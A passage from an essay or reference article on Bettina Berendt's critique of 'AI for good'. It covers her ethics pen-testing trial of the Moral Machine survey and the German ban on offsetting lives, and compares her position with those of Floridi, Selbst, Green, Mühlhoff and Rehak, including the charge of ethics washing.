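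Some of the participants' technical remarks were too hopeful, such as the suggestion that a self-driving electric car could simply stop. Berendt replies that stopping distance includes both the distance a car covers before it or its driver reacts and the distance it needs to brake. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react covers about 14 metres, and braking on a dry road takes roughly another 14. A computer may react faster, but braking distance depends on the tyres, the road and above all the speed, since doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A car that did stop at once would also risk being hit from behind. Berendt concludes that such discussions should include a thorough introduction to the technology, which a team would have to provide for any outsiders it invites.

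### The German ban on offsetting lives

Another participant in Edmonton asked why anyone should decide about human life in this way. Berendt connects this question to a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a provision allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that this would violate the human dignity of the innocent people on board by treating them as mere instruments. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars and prohibited "offsetting" lives against one another, whether by number or by characteristics such as age or gender.

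The ban does not cover every attempt to minimise the number of victims. In her talk on teaching AI ethics, *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous vehicles*, Berendt (2021) quotes a passage in which the commission accepts that programming a car to do so could be justified, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. For example, a rule that makes all cars slow down near crossings protects people before anyone knows who might be hit. But the commission would not allow a car to kill one person in an emergency to save three others.

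Awad and colleagues noticed that the German rules contradict the majority's preferences in their survey. Berendt argues that the disagreement is more fundamental, because the survey treats a majority vote as a suitable way to find moral rules, while Germany, as a militant democracy, holds that no majority may decide some matters. Berendt also mentions Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, in which the audience votes on the case of the hijacked plane. The majority reliably favours shooting it down, which the court had forbidden.

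This criticism is the trial's most substantial result because it concerns the procedure for choosing values as well as the values respondents chose. It does not show that the German position is correct. The commission itself called the position controversial in law and ethics, and Awad and colleagues had written that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They thought these preferences mattered partly because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

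### Weaknesses of the trial

Berendt's two main conclusions are that the remarks fitted the four lead questions well and that the outsiders found limitations overlooked in the survey. The first is weak evidence for the method. Berendt alone took the notes, discarded two remarks as unclear and sorted the rest. The participants had also heard the four questions beforehand. The categories are loose enough to fit almost any remark. For instance, "who defines the problem" includes a complaint that the trolley problem has no practical relevance and another that driving schools do not discuss such situations.

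On the second conclusion, Berendt writes that the limitations found by the authors and by the four audiences were "completely disjoint". Berendt's own list contradicts this. It contains three limitations from Awad and colleagues, and each has a close counterpart among the audiences' remarks:

- Awad and colleagues noted that the survey assumes the car recognises people's characteristics with certainty. A participant in Edmonton objected that it assumes the car can observe all of the victims' properties.
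- They noted that their respondents were self-selected, but thought this a minor problem because such people resemble the likely first buyers. A student in Ghent raised the same focus on buyers as a fault, since pedestrians who never buy a car would have little say.
- They noted that the survey treats life and death as certain outcomes. Another participant in Edmonton observed that it assumes the victims just stand there.

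The first pair is nearly identical, and Berendt acknowledges in discussing the second that both remarks refer to the same issue. The comparison was also uneven, because authors who list limitations in a journal article have less reason to question their whole approach than an audience asked to do so. A more modest version of the conclusion holds up, since the audiences raised matters that the three limitations omit, including public transport, speed limits and whether anyone should make such choices at all.

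Berendt presents the study as a first, informal test and calls the participants partly a convenience sample. Nearly all the comments came from men, although the audiences in Edmonton and Pisa were roughly balanced. Berendt did not recruit any affected group as such, for example blind pedestrians or people who drive for a living. This may have affected which problems the participants raised. Berendt noticed that nobody in any of the groups mentioned the overrepresentation of respondents from Europe, North America and Japan in the Moral Machine, even though all four audiences had seen the map.

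The trial also stopped before the last step of a pen-test. Awad and colleagues did not attend and did not revise anything in response, so the trial provides no evidence that the method improves a design. No group worked through a checklist for comparison.

The computer scientists at the VeriLearn meeting became more interested when the discussion turned to choices that engineers already make, an observation that may help people who organise such sessions. One such choice is the shape of a car's body, which affects how badly it injures a pedestrian. Berendt cites a related example from Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which a car that leaves more room for a cyclist on one side leaves less for the vehicles on the other. Over many journeys, the programmed distance affects who gets hurt, even though no single journey involves a decision about whom to kill.

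### Later use in teaching

Berendt used the approach in a university course on AI ethics, described in the 2021 talk. Students read the Moral Machine article, looked for its unstated assumptions and compared it with other ways of posing a problem. One exercise concerned the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. A designer can write a rule for choosing which patient gets the last ventilator, or try to slow the spread of the disease so that fewer hospitals have to choose. A commenter quoted in the slides asked whether the survey's criminal icon for jaywalkers had made respondents think worse of them.

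The course was not a second trial, since the students had no designer to advise. Berendt found that in their own presentations they tended to list pros and cons more than they questioned assumptions. They may have been reluctant to challenge authority, or may have found listing pros and cons easier. The talk also describes an older teaching exercise, limited to privacy, in which students did have designers to advise. Students in one course developed a data-analysis project, students in another wrote a privacy assessment and advice on the design, and the first group then finished the project and explained how it had dealt with the problems.

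VeriLearn ended in December 2021, according to researchportal.be. Berendt has since studied why computer scientists find socially oriented work hard to do. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Berendt, Kristen M. Scott, Miriam Fahimi and others argue that organisational conditions limit how much of this research computer scientists can carry out, according to the abstract on the website *Dr. Kristen M. Scott*. The same conditions would probably limit a pen-test, since somebody has to find the outsiders, explain the technology to them and leave enough time to change the design afterwards.

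## Berendt's place among supporters and critics of "AI for good"

Berendt expects that designers who question their goals will build better systems. Other writers on "AI for good" disagree about the main obstacle. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues think projects lack sound criteria. Andrew Selbst and Ben Green, who study the social effects of algorithms, blame how computer scientists frame their tasks. Rainer Mühlhoff and Rainer Rehak blame economic and political power, and doubt that better designs can do much about it. Berendt agrees with each on some points.

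### Criteria for successful projects

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, start from the same gap as Berendt. They complain that the AI for Good summit addresses individual areas, such as famine relief, without explaining what makes a project good. One failure they cite is IBM's cancer software, which relied on synthetic training data and on US medical protocols, which do not apply worldwide. The software gave wrong treatment suggestions, and doctors rejected it.

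Floridi and colleagues define AI for social good as AI that prevents, reduces or resolves problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enables "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. They studied 27 projects and identified seven factors, given here in simpler words:

1. Designers state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and introduce the system in small steps.
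2. They guard against people manipulating the data behind a prediction.
3. They fit interventions to the people who receive them.
4. They fit explanations to those people too, and make the system's purpose clear.
5. They protect privacy and obtain consent for the use of personal data.
6. They pursue the kind of fairness that the situation requires.
7. They leave people room to make sense of things for themselves.

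Some of this overlaps with Berendt's question about side effects and dynamics. For example, software can warn a police department about officers who often use force. An officer who knows that the software counts incidents over a fixed period may be careful only until the count resets. Introducing a system in steps can also reveal mistaken assumptions. Developers of software that planned anti-poaching patrols had assumed fairly flat ground, and corrected the routes after field trials.

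Floridi and colleagues warn against using the factors as a "checklist" that guarantees a good result. They say a team should consider every factor and leave one out only for a clear and morally defensible reason. They also accept that many social problems need something other than AI. Berendt's objection to box-ticking therefore largely does not apply to them.

Berendt's question about who decides is a stronger objection. Floridi and colleagues' definition does not specify who must prefer a "socially preferable" development, and they leave who should evaluate the factors to later research. A team could test police patrol software in steps, protect privacy and correct for biased records, yet still treat drug use as a police matter when residents want treatment. Berendt could say that this project went wrong before the team considered the first factor. Floridi and colleagues could reply that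 outsiders can object to any design indefinitely, and that Berendt gives no rule for when to stop a project, whereas a team with a stated safety requirement at least knows when to halt.

According to RESET's *Public Interest AI*, Theresa Züger's team has a dataset of "public interest AI" projects for tracking developments, identifying what makes projects succeed and helping the people involved find each other. Such projects are a small fraction of all AI applications and have modest budgets. Züger finds the idea that AI will help against climate change hopeful, but wants to understand whether and under what conditions it does. A dataset of this kind could improve on Berendt's survey of 99 conference contributions if it recorded who defined each problem and which alternatives each project's team rejected.

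Some people inside the movement had already reached similar conclusions. Berendt quotes Tanweer and Fiore-Gartland, who drew lessons from Data Science for Social Good projects. They warned that proposing a solution to a social problem does not mean social good will follow, and that teams need to understand the disputes about the problem.

### What technical framing leaves out

Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit, called abstraction, misleads researchers who try to build fair software. In their view, fairness is a property of a social or legal system, such as a criminal court, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

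Selbst and colleagues give the example of a tool that advises judges whether to jail defendants before trial. Suppose it recommends jail for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its maker promises equal treatment. A judge follows every recommendation in one group but releases 10 of the 30 in the other. The court now jails 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 20 in the second, although the software works as promised. They call this the "Framing Trap", meaning that the designer drew the boundary of the system too narrowly, whereas Berendt uses "framing" for the way people describe a problem.

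They identify four more traps, including these two:

- The **Portability Trap** comes from programmers' preference for code they can reuse. The same method can predict who will reoffend, fail to repay a loan or do badly in a job, but fairness may require different things in a court, a bank and an office. Even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.
- The **Formalism Trap** is the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. In US law, firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so a measure that looks only at outcomes misses the difference.

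Selbst and colleagues, like Berendt, criticise the field from within and praise much of its work. They presented their paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and Berendt was on the conference's steering committee when she wrote *AI for the Common Good?!*. Their remedy also resembles hers, since they want designers to focus more on process and less on finished solutions.

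Selbst and colleagues mainly ask what a designer has to include to make a system fair. Berendt also asks whether the system's goal is the right one. A court could account for all its judges' habits and still have a tool that addresses the wrong problem, if defendants mainly object to being jailed before trial at all. Berendt also questions whether producing more knowledge will help, and proposes a way for outsiders to challenge a design.

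Selbst and colleagues could reply that outsiders need their analysis too, because outsiders who attack only the software will miss what people do with its advice. Staff at the Polish employment agencies almost always accepted the software's profile, but American judges follow such tools much less consistently. A promise about the software's recommendations would therefore describe actual decisions fairly well in the Polish agencies but could be badly wrong in an American court.

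### Small improvements and larger political goals

Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018, since revised several times) cites Berendt for the point that data scientists leave "common good" undefined. Green says the same of "social good", arguing that researchers assume crime and poverty are bad and any attempt to reduce them is good. The label therefore covers both projects that hold police accountable and projects that help police classify crimes as gang-related. For one such classification project, researchers in Los Angeles relied on police gang data, which Green describes as notoriously biased. People who live under anti-gang policing may regard such a project as harmful.

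The AI Now Institute cites Berendt's paper in its lexicon entry on "social good" as a source for what the term means, although she argues there that the term needs more definition.

Green's main worry is that data scientists try to change society by improving existing institutions and never consider replacing them. In *"Good" isn't good enough*, a talk for a workshop on AI for social good, Green compares the field to a "greedy algorithm", a method that always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. Such a method can miss larger gains, just as a hiker in fog who only walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill but may never find the mountain behind it.

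In the United States, for example, courts can require defendants to pay money to stay out of jail until trial, and poor defendants may remain in jail because they cannot pay. Some reformers want software that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again, so that judges can detain people based on risk instead of wealth. Others want to end both cash bail and detention before trial. A team that compares its software only with cash bail will never consider ending both. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted such software, announced in February 2020 that it no longer saw the tools as part of the solution.

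Berendt makes a related point about risk scores, citing research by Barabas and colleagues. They warn against treating criminal tendencies as something a person simply has, and against focusing on bail and prison instead of addressing the causes of crime.

However, Green goes further than Berendt, wanting data scientists to recognise that their work is political and to use it for social justice. In a later version of the essay, Green (2022) adds that projects for "social good" rely on "incrementalist" assumptions, meaning they take gradual reform for granted. Berendt could answer that somebody has to define the value of social justice, too. Green partly accepts this, calling for open debate and not expecting all data scientists to share one political vision.

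Green could answer that a procedure is not neutral if a police force chooses the task, supplies the data and invites the critics. This is a serious problem for ethics pen-testing, because the designers decide what to expose. But Green's comparison with a greedy algorithm does not help to weigh lives saved now against a larger change that may never happen. Scotland's naloxone programme, for example, appears to have saved lives without changing the drug laws, and Green accepts that such reforms can be valuable.

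### Economic power

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025), a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, argues that companies build AI systems from data that millions of people produce unintentionally, and that these systems then help to control and exploit people around the world. In his view, an ethics that ignores this power has reached an impasse.

Mühlhoff criticizes work on fairness most sharply in the book's final chapter, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*. He writes that researchers who look for biases give the industry a free service that it should perform itself. Suppose academics find that a hiring tool gives women lower scores. The company corrects the tool, advertises it as fair and sells it to more employers. Female applicants benefit from the correction, but the company has gained influence over hiring, and applicants still cannot refuse to be scored.

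Mühlhoff's questions about who benefits and who is heard are close to Berendt's, and both authors think that the trolley problem distracts from more important choices. He also asks which business model drives a product, which is not one of Berendt's lead questions. His main remedy is for democratic states to regulate the companies. Berendt also sees a role for law, and points to the European Union's data protection rules, which can require an organisation to assess a project's impact before processing personal data.

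Mühlhoff could describe a pen-test as another free service, in which residents and charities improve a company's product. Berendt could reply that they may also advise a city not to buy the product, and that people whom a biased tool is harming now cannot wait for a new law. They disagree less than this suggests, because Mühlhoff objects to work on bias only when it fails to confront the links between injustice and profit. Whether repairs strengthen the industry is partly a factual question, and to answer it researchers would have to find out whether companies sell more, or face less regulation, after they correct a bias. Mühlhoff says he is writing for sympathetic readers and is not trying to persuade sceptics.

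Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, examines the belief that AI can find solutions above politics. Rehak compares three uses:

- A factory uses AI to predict when a machine will fail. Hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method.
- A school uses AI to improve learning. People share the goal but disagree about teaching methods and about how much data to collect on children.
- A government uses AI to make "better" decisions. People disagree about what "better" means, so the system has no agreed goal to pursue.

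In the last case, Rehak argues that the promise is circular because people hope AI will settle a political disagreement that they have to settle themselves before they can tell the AI what to optimise. This is close to Berendt's account of how a social problem becomes a technical task. The argument also holds for much more capable AI. Such a system could suggest compromises or show the consequences of each option, but people would still have to decide whether a city needs parking spaces more than parks.

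Rehak applies the argument to claims that AI will make the world sustainable. AI can reduce the energy that data centres use for cooling, but lower costs can lead companies to build more of them. If ten centres each use 100 units of energy and AI cuts this to 90, building two more raises the total from 1,000 units to 1,080. Rehak also argues that governments already know enough about deforestation and emissions to act, and that the obstacle is a problem of power. He quotes the criticism that enthusiasm for "sustainable AI" "primarily serves hegemonic interests", meaning the interests of those who already dominate.

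Berendt also thinks the field overrates knowledge, but in her Scottish example a government did act on what the data showed, which limits how far Rehak's argument applies. Rehak works at the Weizenbaum Institute, where Berendt is a director, but this isn't evidence that she shares his conclusions.

### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. For example, a company might publish a list of principles, tell legislators that no new law is needed, and keep selling the same product. Green, citing Wagner and others, writes that technology companies use ethics this way to resist regulation. Mühlhoff extends the charge to philosophers who write guidelines for companies, and Rehak writes that debates about ethics sometimes conceal harmful business.

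Green also cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers the ACM's code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour. The result is evidence that a code may not work, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted the code in bad faith. To show ethics washing, a critic has to compare what a company promised with what it did afterwards.

In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt argues that well-meaning researchers can still choose a bad definition of a problem or overlook the people it affects. She does not accuse anyone of ethics washing. Her criticism is easier to test than that accusation, because readers don't need to know a team's motives to check whether it considered other definitions.

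Companies could still use her own proposal for ethics washing. A company could invite critics to a pen-test, advertise the event and change nothing, much as an agency can hold a consultation for show. Publishing the critics' objections and the company's response to each would make this harder.

### Berendt's work since 2021

In her later work, Berendt pays more attention to the organisations where designers work. The 2022 study with jobseekers traced much of the difficulty to the role of employment agencies, and the 2024 paper on fairness traced it to researchers' working conditions.

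These studies bring Berendt somewhat closer to Mühlhoff and Rehak, because they place part of the obstacle outside the design. But a public agency that rations its budget is a different obstacle from a company that profits from people's data, and neither conclusion amounts to Mühlhoff's claim that repairing a design can strengthen the industry behind it. Both papers are also weaker evidence of Berendt's own position than the 2018 paper, because she wrote them with colleagues.
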